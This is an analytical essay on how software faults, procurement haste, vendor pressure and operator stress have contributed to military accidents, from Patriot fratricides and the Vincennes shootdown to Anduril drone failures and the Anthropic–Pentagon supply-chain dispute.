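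US Central Command emphasised the failed transponder. Its investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile that disabled its radar, but nobody was hurt.

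After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an extra check before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it, but had crews put the launchers on standby so that it couldn't fire. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this went wrong on 2 April. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. A battalion-level officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that crews should prepare. But the system was in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile flew towards the false track and hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

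Central Command's account, as summarised in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs on whether anyone meant to fire. In it, one battery and the command centre both mistook the jet for a missile. A second battery closer to the front then made the same mistake, and everyone became more confident because the reports matched. The command centre then ordered two missiles launched.

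On either account, the matching reports deserved little weight. Ding notes that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks. If that happened here, both reports came from one fault, and the crews mistakenly treated them as independent evidence.

Friendly flights also far outnumbered enemy missiles. According to a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and probably stopped every one. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. The task force estimated that the roughly 60 deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations, one mistake per million would be enough to produce two fratricides.

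### Which theory explains Patriot?

The F/A-18 case looks most like a normal accident. Radar interference combined with automatic mode, an ambiguous order and a rule keeping launchers on standby, which was itself a safety measure. There was hardly any time to sort out the problem.

Poor practice is also well documented. Hawley writes that after 1991 the Army cut training and put less experienced people in Patriot crews, who learned rote drills and learned to trust the machine. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

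Ding doubts that better crews could have done much with so little time and information. The British inquiry gives some reason to disagree. It found that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. A crew with a better picture of the airspace would also have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

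Ding's strongest evidence is about hazards that were known beforehand. The Defense Science Board task force reports that IFF had performed badly in many training exercises, and says it couldn't understand why nobody had gotten the problem fixed. Operational testing, in which soldiers try a system under conditions close to combat, had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army didn't correct the fault or cover it in training.

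The design of Patriot's automatic mode also supports Ding. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where little else would be flying. The mode gave Patriot operators few chances to influence a decision. Hawley warned about it in a 1992 paper. By his account, a member of the Army's investigating team read the paper 12 years later and said it had predicted everything that happened.

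However, Ding's theory doesn't cover the Tornado's dead transponder, the missing codes or the equipment still in transit. Hawley, whose evidence Ding relies on heavily, accepts parts of all three theories. He calls such mistakes normal accidents, says that Patriot units fell short of high reliability, and blames an "irreversible waterfall" in development. This seems right, because the theories mostly describe different stages of the same accident. Ding's theory adds most on where to intervene, because the Army had years to narrow the rules that produced a bad classification, while a crew has one minute to catch it.

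After 2003, the Army added pre-firing checks to Patriot and put similar incidents into training. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the same sorts of mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

In a similar accident in December 2024, the Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The crew of the lost jet ejected and survived. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF and data link were faulty and that the sailors on watch didn't know the IFF was down. The Navy then found that the IFF software problem affected other ships, and it spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system they share. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the investigation also blamed a long pattern of rushed training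 and held the captain responsible for the decision to fire.

### Touch screens on a destroyer

On 21 August 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain turned suddenly into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. About an hour earlier, the captain had switched the ship's navigation system to backup mode, which let crew at several stations take over the steering. They became confused about which station controlled which propeller. The controls were on touch screens, so the crew couldn't feel their positions as they could with physical levers.

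Poor interfaces explain much of this. Sailors told the Navy that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid turning the rudder by accident, and that they ignored fault messages because the display was hard to read. According to Ding, the programme never consulted the Navy's own experts on designing equipment for people. When the Navy surveyed its crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

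Fatigue and poor training also contributed, as the high-reliability researchers would expect. But the case counts against their idea that experienced people make a system safer when they can bypass its procedures. The captain regularly used backup mode, partly because he couldn't understand some of the automatic functions, and backup mode removed built-in safeguards.

### A planning tool that broke and recovered

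Ding's example of a better method is Kessel Run, a US Air Force organisation that builds its own software in small steps and gets users' feedback on each one. Its planning tool assigned takeoff and landing slots during the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the United States and its allies flew out more than 120,000 people in 17 days.

The tool began to fail when the number of flights grew beyond what it could handle. Within 12 hours, the engineers had made several repairs, testing them on a copy of the tool while liaison officers talked to its users. Lockheed Martin had begun work in 2006 on an earlier program to modernise the same kind of software. After ten years, that program still had little contact with its users.

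This is good evidence that close contact with users speeds up repairs, but weaker evidence that it prevents faults, since the tool did break down. The stakes were also lower than with a missile battery. Ding says a failure could have sent up a plane without refuelling support, forcing it to land somewhere that wouldn't accept the passengers.

### What four cases can prove

Ding's remaining case is the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He chose accidents that other scholars had used as standard examples of the older theories, to give his own theory a harder test. The cases show convincingly that decisions made years earlier contributed to the accidents.

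These cases can't show that the waterfall method makes accidents more common. If contractors used it for 95% of military systems, about 95% of accidents would involve waterfall software even if the method made no difference. To measure the effect, we would need to know how often waterfall systems ran safely and how often systems built in small steps did not. Kessel Run is the only case of software built in small steps, and it covers one mission.

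All four cases are American, which Ding attributes to his access to archives and interviewees. Official records may also understate the evidence for his theory. An expert on military accidents told him that boards of inquiry tend not to investigate design because they usually consist of officers who want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials.

### Two drone-boat accidents

Newer projects use faster methods and still have accidents. In July 2025, the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off California when one stalled. While officials tried to fix a software problem, another drone boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos, reported that the boats came from two rival American companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support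 boat capsized and threw its captain into the sea, but rescuers pulled him out.

A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment. The Pentagon has since paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. L3Harris says its product is safe.

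Nobody has published the exact fault, but a made-up example shows how two sound programs can fail together. Suppose the autonomy software sends the boat a speed ten times a second. If the messages stop, the boat's own controller keeps following the last speed it received, because its programmers didn't want a brief radio gap to halt the boat. The autonomy programmers assumed the boat would stop instead. When they shut down their software for a repair, the boat carries on at 30 knots. Both programs meet their specifications and would pass their own company's tests.

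Some software faults show up only in a test of the whole system. In the early 1990s, GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* was already criticising defence projects for skipping such tests.

A Pentagon spokesperson called the boat trials part of a "competitive and iterative approach, between operators and industry", which is close to what Ding recommends. That approach is meant to find faults in trials, so the accidents don't refute him. But they show that the trials need safeguards, such as an independent switch that cuts the engine and a rule against towing a boat while its autonomy software is running.

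### What learned models add

A programmer can specify exactly how accurate a clock must be, but no one can write a complete specification for recognising a tank, because it would need a rule for every angle, season, coat of paint and kind of damage. British investigators could see that Patriot's rules for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, but a learned classifier could have the same fault without containing any rule that a person could read.

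A fault in a trained model would also be hard to find afterwards. GAO's staff confirmed Patriot's clock error by examining its programs and the machine instructions responsible. In a trained model, the code that runs the network may be correct while the mistake lies in the millions or billions of numbers that training produced, few of which mean anything on their own.

Testers have to rely largely on trials, and ruling out rare faults takes very many of them. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. To show with that confidence that a model misclassifies friendly aircraft less than once in a million observations, testers would need about three million independent observations without a mistake. The result would apply only to conditions like those in the test.

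Retraining a model can also introduce new faults. A programmer who corrects one line of ordinary code can usually work out which functions depend on it, but retraining can change a model's answers anywhere. Suppose the old model classified 900 of 1,000 test pictures correctly and the new one gets 930. It may have fixed 60 mistakes and made 30 new ones. If those 30 are all ambulances that it now labels as troop carriers, the update is dangerous, although accuracy has risen by three percentage points. Comparing the two versions picture by picture would reveal this, but only if the test set contains ambulances.

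Ding's remedy, frequent updates, lets developers act on what soldiers tell them and adapt models when an enemy repaints its equipment. But every update can also introduce faults. During the Gulf conflict, the Army modified Patriot's software six times, and an incomplete modification helped to cause the failure at Dhahran. An army that updates often should rerun all its tests on each version, add a test for every past accident, and keep the previous version ready to restore. Ding doubts that continuous updating suits systems such as nuclear command and control.

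### Which older lessons carry over

Ding mainly argues that AI will reach the armed forces as software, through the same contracts and offices as other software. Much of any AI weapon is ordinary code. A drone may recognise trucks with a learned model, but its clock, its radio link and the button that launches it work much as they did in 1991, so an officer can still press "ready" without knowing that this will fire the weapon.

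Several precautions from the older cases apply to AI with little change. Systems should record what they do, because outsiders' recordings were the only reason anyone found the clock error in time to write a fix. Warnings should contain numbers. A crew can follow "do not use in snow until someone has checked 100 detections", but "the model may be less accurate in unusual conditions" is as useless to them as "very long run times" was. Operators should try the controls while engineers can still change them. When an army gives a system a new job, as it did with Patriot, it should recheck the old assumptions.

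Tests should also reproduce wartime conditions. After Dhahran, the Army ran Patriot for long periods to look for similar faults. That was sensible, but it wouldn't have prevented the friendly-fire deaths of 2003, when the problem was the large number of friendly aircraft in the sky. A better test for an air-defence system would run for a week without a restart, with thousands of friendly flights, some broken transponders and perhaps nine enemy missiles.

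## How do commercial pressure and haste affect what gets fielded?

In June 2025, a drone boat capsized the boat towing it. The drone boat belonged to Replicator, a Pentagon programme that then had less than two months left to deliver thousands of drones. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reprints Manson's account of the accident. An operator on the dock accidentally sent the drone boat a message that released its safety lock, and it switched to autonomous mode. In that mode it had to stay 80 metres away from every other object, but it was still tied to the towboat. It sped off and swerved in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized, then turned back towards it while the captain was in the water.

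Manson writes that pressure was building as the deadline approached, but an operator can press the wrong button in an unhurried programme too. Haste might better explain why the boats had no physical button to block such a command until engineers added one afterwards. This is still a guess, because no public document shows that anyone proposed the button earlier and dropped it to save time.

Most evidence on commercial pressure shows that a company or an official had a reason to hurry, but not that the pressure caused harm. To show cause, an investigator would need something like a message telling staff to skip a snow test because of an upcoming investor meeting, or a comparison of hurried and unhurried programmes. The public record has almost nothing of either kind.

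### Claims that run ahead of tests

Anduril's record is the best documented of any new weapons company. Most of the documentation comes from two November 2025 reports, Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* and a Wall Street Journal investigation. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarises both. Vincent (2026) describes a newer case in *U.S. military’s Anduril Dive-LD drone was ‘dead in the water’*.

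| When | System and setting | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 2022 | Ghost reconnaissance drones, Ukraine | Jamming and terrain upset their flight plans |
| Until 2024 | Altius drones, Ukraine's security service (SBU) | They crashed and missed targets, and the SBU stopped using them |
| January 2025 | Ghost X, US Army exercise in Germany | One spun out of control and crashed near soldiers |
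| May 2025 | Boats running Anduril's Lattice software, US Navy exercise | More than a dozen rejected commands and idled |
| August 2025 | Interceptor drone, Oregon | It crashed and started a 22-acre fire |
| November 2025 | Altius, US Air Force tests | One nosedived 8,000 feet and another spiralled to the ground |
| September 2026 | Dive-LD underwater drone, near the Strait of Hormuz | It lay broken down for more than a day before Iran announced its capture |

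Some of these failures may have nothing to do with AI. Anduril blames a rotor for the Ghost X crash, and nobody has published a cause for the two Altius crashes or the Dive-LD breakdown.

The clearest software failure occurred when the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats. Its crews spent the night towing the idle ones to shore, finishing at 9 a.m. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes the Journal's account of the follow-up report, in which four sailors wrote that the company had misguided the military and committed continuous safety violations. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and checked immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. The sailors' warning deserves weight because they took part in the exercise and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, but they didn't explain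 why the configuration was wrong.

Meanwhile, Anduril was calling Altius battle-ready. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, said in March 2025 that the drones had destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. This could be true even though the SBU had given up on them, since other Ukrainian units also had them. Britain's defence ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with its Altius drones. Ukraine's armed forces treat such information as secret, so an outside buyer could hear Luckey's claim more easily than the SBU's complaint.

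On the day of the Air Force demonstration, the Pentagon announced another Altius purchase, worth up to $50 million. The purchase looks worse than it is, because officials had presumably negotiated it earlier and the contract was for "testing, training and supportability". The record shows that Anduril claimed more than its results supported, but not that those claims misled a buyer.

Europe has a similar case. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that Virtus, an attack drone from the German company Stark, had missed its target in all four attempts during trials with British and German forces. Stark replied that its drones had crashed a hundred times and that this was how it developed them.

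### When is failure part of development?

Anduril gives the same defence. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reports that the company runs thousands of tests a year, with more than 200 engineers at six sites, and that it admits "we do fail … a lot". In one trial, a routine check found a software fault that made the Altius launch tube recoil dangerously. Engineers paused the demonstration to fix it, and the drone flew two days later.

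Hart, who co-wrote a book with Palantir's technology chief, argues that an explosion on the test range is better than one on the battlefield. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that the bad press comes from disrupting an industry, which leads others to look for ways to knock a company down. He may be right about his rivals' motives, but those motives don't affect whether the Air Force's test summary is accurate.

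The defence works well for the launch tube, because nobody was relying on the drone and the engineers found and removed the fault before the flight. It works less well for Ghost, because Ukrainian soldiers needed that drone when it failed. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how jamming and terrain could disrupt the drone's flight plans. Anduril answered that everyone had trouble with jamming at first, and that the improved Ghost X reached the front in December 2023, which was nearly two years into the full-scale war.

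The defence doesn't apply to the Dive-LD, because that drone was surveying waters for a military operation. US Central Command called it an older, defective model and did not explain the defect. An exercise is the right place to discover a software fault in the boats, but only if the people nearby are safe when it appears.

The fairest criticism comes from *The Arsenal Isn't Ready Yet*, in the newsletter Defense Tech Signals. It argues that failed tests are normal, but that a company can't advertise a product as ready for battle and then explain its faults as those of a prototype. A supplier could avoid this by stating whether each version is a prototype or a finished product, and which tests it has passed.

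Anduril also gives too few numbers for anyone to judge whether its failures are rare. A spokesperson called them "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and said Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but didn't give the results. Two crashes would be a rate of 0.5% in 400 flights but 20% in ten. The company also says one brigade performed "300 percent more effectively" with Ghost X than units without it, but Chomsky, who reported the claim, doesn't say what the company measured.

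Anduril argues that "an 85 percent solution" today is much better than a perfect one that comes too late. Suppose an army flies 100 drone missions a month for two years. With the 85% drone, it gets 2,040 successes and 360 failures. If it waits a year for a perfect drone, it gets 1,200 successes and no failures. Using the early drone is clearly better if a failure only wastes a drone. But if each failure does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a success does good, the army should wait. A reconnaissance drone that crashes in a field is well below that limit, while an attack drone that hits a friendly truck is probably above it.

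### What investors reward

A company that depends on investors has to show them progress before it needs more money. Anduril's valuation more than tripled between late 2022 and November 2025, to $30.5 billion, and its co-founder Palmer Luckey has said he plans to take it public. Palantir is already public, and Reuters reported that its shares fell 7.5% on the day news broke of an Army memo about faults in a system it was helping to build.

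A drop like that gives a supplier reason both to keep test results private and to find its products' faults before outsiders do. Nothing published links a funding round or planned share sale to a decision to ship Altius, Lattice or any other product early, so investors' timetables remain only a possible cause of harm. Older defence contractors have shareholders too, and private investors are unlikely to explain the faults in Patriot.

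### The Army's "very high risk" memo

The memo concerned Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a system meant to connect an army division's commanders, data and guns. The U.S. Army announced on 18 July that it had given the work to a team led by Anduril (*Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, 2025). The deal was an "other transaction" agreement, which avoids many of the usual procurement rules. According to BNN Bloomberg (2025), Anduril boasted that it had a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract.

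On 5 September, seven weeks after the award, Army official Gabriele Chiulli signed a security assessment. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes its finding of "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance". Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'* reports that any authorised user could reach all the data, the system kept no log of what users did, and several outside companies' applications had serious vulnerabilities. Chiulli concluded that the Army had to treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an enemy would gain lasting, undetectable access.

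An intruder might be able to change coordinates in a system that passes targets to guns. Without a log, investigators would struggle to tell an intruder's change from a soldier's typing error.

The Army's chief information officer, Leo Garciga, said that most of the problems took days or weeks to resolve and that one application still needed work. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot. The first exercise with the prototype took place in late September, and by the end of that month Anduril was advertising that soldiers had fired 26 live howitzer missions. It is unclear from the public statements which faults the team had fixed before the guns fired.

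This case is the best available evidence that haste affects quality, because programmers tend to put off access controls and logs when they need a demonstration in eight weeks. Anduril's Zach Kramer told a reporter that the company was not waiting to create "some sort of perfect system", according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). But early prototypes built on slow schedules also lack logs, and no one has published a comparison. The case also shows a check working as it should, since an official outside the development team found the faults and the team then fixed most of them.

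### Who answers for the whole system?

Palantir responded to the memo by saying that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. The memo's assessment also covered the applications running on that platform, so the system as a whole could be insecure even if Palantir's statement is true.

L3Harris gave a similar answer about the capsized towboat. It had supplied the autonomy software, and BlackSea had built the boat. The operator who sent the mistaken message did not work for L3Harris, and the published accounts don't say who employed them. After the Minab strike, Palantir similarly distinguished its software from the data that customers put into it. Each of these statements can be accurate and still leave nobody responsible for checking that the parts work together.

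There is some evidence of what caused the boat accidents, though it comes only from the anonymous source who told Reuters about them. That source partly blamed a fault where two companies' products meet, which is where unclear responsibility would do the most damage.

Proprietary code makes such faults harder to find, since a navy that can't read the autonomy software has to ask its maker what went wrong. No public investigation has traced an AI accident to this kind of secrecy, so it too is only a possible cause. An engineer with access to the boat's code might notice that a single message could release the safety lock, but reading the code that runs a learned model reveals little about how the model will classify a striped truck. For learned models, a customer gains more from a contract that lets it run any test it likes, keep full logs and decide when to install a new version.

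### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The military began using Claude in 2024, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Two years later the Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Talks broke down, and on 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. The designation lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts over risks such as spying or sabotage.

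The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, started removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. Yet the Pentagon also required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which Anthropic called a contradiction. The requirement is good evidence that the Pentagon depended on one supplier, because a customer with a ready substitute wouldn't need six months of service from a company it had labelled a security risk. It doesn't show that this dependence caused any failure in the field.

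The Pentagon's side argues that a commander can't rely on a tool whose maker may block a lawful order. The America First Policy Institute was the only group to file a brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer said that a company may decline the military's business but can't become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". He argued that elected officials should set the terms of war.

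Anthropic's side argues that the company stated its limits openly, which is the opposite of sabotage, and that the government was punishing it for its views. Seventeen former national security officials supported the company in October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they warned that other AI companies would avoid building in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could get them blacklisted.

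Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the government, whose record she called "slim". She found that it had wanted to make an example of Anthropic and had no articulable basis to believe the company would sabotage its model.

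A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the separate designation by two votes to one on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, said the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it refused authorised tasks. The majority didn't doubt the company's good intentions but held that they were irrelevant under this law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as saying that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

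On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may continue removing Claude, but the appeals ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using it.

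Neither side has pointed to an operation that failed because Claude refused a task, or to one where its limits prevented a disaster. Some of the practical risk comes from surprise. Officers plan around a missile's maximum range because they know it in advance, and they could plan around refusals too if the supplier listed what its model won't do and the military tested the list. A refusal that first appears in the middle of an operation would be a serious fault, whatever the reason. Testing can't settle who should set the limits, because that question is about democratic accountability and a company's right to choose its business.

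### The customer's own hurry

The Pentagon has been pushing its suppliers to move faster while reducing some of its own checks. In late May 2025, Hegseth ordered cuts to the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees such testing across the armed forces and reports its findings to Congress. Under his order, the office would keep 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and lose its contractor support. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year and said the office duplicated work done elsewhere.

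The cuts can't explain the idle boats, because that exercise took place in the same month. They also didn't stop the Air Force from recording the Altius crashes in November, since the services run their own tests. They are more likely to matter for faults that a service would prefer not to publicise. A smaller office has fewer people to question a favourable test report, but evidence of a missed fault may take years to emerge.

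Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 makes speed an explicit goal, on the grounds that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment (a mismatch between what a model does and what its users want). It calls for the newest commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of public release. It also calls for AI contracts to allow any lawful use, the term at the centre of the dispute with Anthropic.

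Thirty days of testing is enough to find common faults but may miss rare ones. If testers ran 1,000 independent trials a day and saw no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in 10,000. That would be reassuring for a program that summarises supply reports, but a program that examines millions of friendly aircraft tracks could still make hundreds of mistakes.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. An Altius drone could still be fielded without this review if its owner operates it as a semi-autonomous weapon. The requirement also doesn't cover Maven and NGC2, because they are decision-support systems, even if a gun crew fires at coordinates they supply.

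Congress has begun to address this by requiring the Pentagon, in section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, to form a team that will write a common framework for assessing AI models, including their performance and security. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the framework covers models used for advice and analysis. It is due by June 2027, so the strategy's 30-day target came first and there is not yet a finished standard for judging models.

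Suppliers also have a say in what the Pentagon buys next. In September 2026, Hegseth set up Project Meridian, with Luckey as one of its leaders, to recommend future military technology. Three watchdog groups have sued over its secrecy. On 23 November a federal judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the project's records and called it "entirely opaque", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). MITRE, the non-profit that runs the project, says taking part gives no company an advantage in procurement. Luckey's role creates a conflict of interest, but the project hasn't yet published recommendations that could show whether it has affected them.

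### The cost of buying slowly

Slow procurement can also lead to deaths. The US Army was under no commercial pressure and had years to correct the known Patriot faults that contributed to the deaths of 2003. Ding blames traditional development for leaving such faults in place.

Anduril makes much the same case. Its strategy chief, Christian Brose, told Congress in his opening statement that the US defence industry had failed to keep pace with new threats and technology (Brose, 2024). Some legislators agree. At an April hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a speaker complained that other navies had understood the need to move fast on drone boats while the US Navy lagged behind.

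The companies' strongest argument is how quickly they repair faults. Anduril fixed the launch tube in two days, and the NGC2 team took weeks to fix faults that could have waited until the next scheduled upgrade under a traditional contract. An army facing new Russian jamming can't wait years for a fix. But all of these repairs came after someone had noticed and reported a fault. Speed doesn't help with faults nobody knows about, and a fast supplier may be adding new ones with every update.

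The Replicator programme also fell far short of its goal despite its emphasis on speed, delivering hundreds of drones by its August 2025 deadline. Manson writes that its creators were still not comfortable putting live ammunition on an unmanned vessel. Their restraint counts in their favour, because arming the vessel could have killed someone.

### Independent tests, incident reports and payment for results

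The NGC2 memo is a small success for independent testing. Importantly, the person who signed it wasn't responsible for delivering the prototype on time. However, outside testers know the system less well than its makers, and they can delay fielding if every update has to wait for them. An army could reduce the delay by requiring only automatic tests for minor updates and saving full trials for a new task, a new sensor or a retrained model.

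Later buyers also need to see test results. Taiwan received 131 Anduril drones in 2025, and the Air Force's summary of the Altius crashes became public only because Reuters obtained it. The United States could share such summaries with allied customers in confidence. This would protect military secrets, and foreign ministries would not have to rely mainly on a company's advertising.

Incident reporting addresses the missing numbers, but existing public databases can't provide them. OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025) comes from a monitor that collects press articles and uses AI to classify them. The monitor labels the same Altius crashes an "incident" under some articles and a "hazard" under others, depending on whether a wrecked drone counts as harm. It also can't include events that journalists never heard about.

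A useful military report would record the software version, the settings, the weather, any jamming, and whether anyone was in danger. It would also include near misses, such as a drone boat that started moving and stopped by itself. The armed forces would also need to log every hour of normal use to calculate a failure rate. Anduril says 13 Army units flew Ghost X for more than 1,200 hours in a year. Six crashes in that time would be about one every 200 hours, which a buyer could compare with the rate for a rival drone.

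Companies have a reason to keep quiet about their accidents, so a voluntary reporting scheme would mostly get reports from the honest ones. The Pentagon could make reporting a condition of every contract and protect the people who report, including sailors who criticise a favoured supplier. After the June 2025 boat accident, the Replicator companies agreed to start sharing safety lessons. Another collision followed within weeks, though two cases are far too few to judge whether sharing lessons works.

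Payment terms can also help. In a Navy contract worth up to $2.9 billion for submarine production, payments depend on demonstrated output, so Anduril carries most of the risk, according to Shephard Media's *Anduril’s $6.6bn wager on fixing America’s submarine bottleneck*. Output is easy to count, but paying for each finished drone rewards quantity whether or not the drones work. For AI, the customer could withhold part of the price until the product passes a trial under conditions the supplier hasn't seen, and another part until soldiers have used it successfully for six months.

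## How do stress and time pressure change the way commanders use AI?

A trial can measure how often a drone hits its target, but it reveals much less about how a sleep-deprived officer under fire will use the drone's video with one minute to decide.

Psychologists have found that threat and time pressure narrow people's attention to whatever seems most dangerous, so they can miss a number on the screen in front of them. People under pressure also consider fewer options, often take the first one that seems workable, and tend to interpret unclear evidence as what they expected to see. Narrow attention and quick choices can save lives, because a crew facing an incoming missile has no time to compare eight responses. Interpreting evidence to fit an expectation is more dangerous, because people who do it think they are seeing what is there.

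Stress can lead commanders to trust AI too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion). Suppose a ship's officer who expects an attack immediately accepts a wrong "hostile" label on an aircraft. The next day, the same officer dismisses a correct "civilian" label as an enemy trick. The officer trusted the software only when it agreed with what they expected. Time pressure makes both errors more likely because it prevents the officer from checking the label. If looking up an aircraft's track takes 40 seconds and only 30 remain, the officer has to trust either the label or a hunch.

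Discounting contrary evidence can be rational. Suppose an airliner is five times as likely as an attacking fighter to climb steadily. An officer who starts at even odds and sees a steady climb should put the probability of an airliner at 83%. An officer who has just heard a trusted colleague identify a fighter might start at 20 to 1 in favour of a fighter, and the same climb would still leave the odds at 4 to 1, or 80%, that it is a fighter. This officer has reasoned correctly from a bad starting point. Seeing a climbing aircraft as descending is a different and worse kind of mistake, and it seems to have happened on the USS Vincennes.

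### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. About seven minutes later, Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the crew's accounts with recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system, which captured the system's own data and what operators did at their consoles.

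| | Aegis recordings | What the crew reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altitude at launch | 12,950 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder | Ordinary air traffic code | Military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Course | Inside a civilian air corridor | Turning to attack |

The misidentification of the airliner as an F-14 began with a stray signal. A sailor had aimed a transponder reader at Bandar Abbas, and it didn't follow the airliner automatically. It briefly showed a military code, most likely from an aircraft on the ground, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. He announced a possible F-14, and another operator put that label on the large display. The main Aegis system never recorded a military code for the airliner.

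The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend. A sailor checked the airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late.

Captain Will Rogers learned of the aircraft less than four minutes before he decided to fire. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The ship radioed repeated warnings but got no answer. Rogers's air-defence adviser wanted to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but Rogers held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from it.

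Over the last few miles, whenever the internal radio circuit was free, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was speeding up and descending, though his own screen would have shown it climbing. Witnesses said he was yelling by the end. The adviser, who told investigators "I had no reason to doubt them," passed the reports to Rogers without looking at the readout on the console in front of him.

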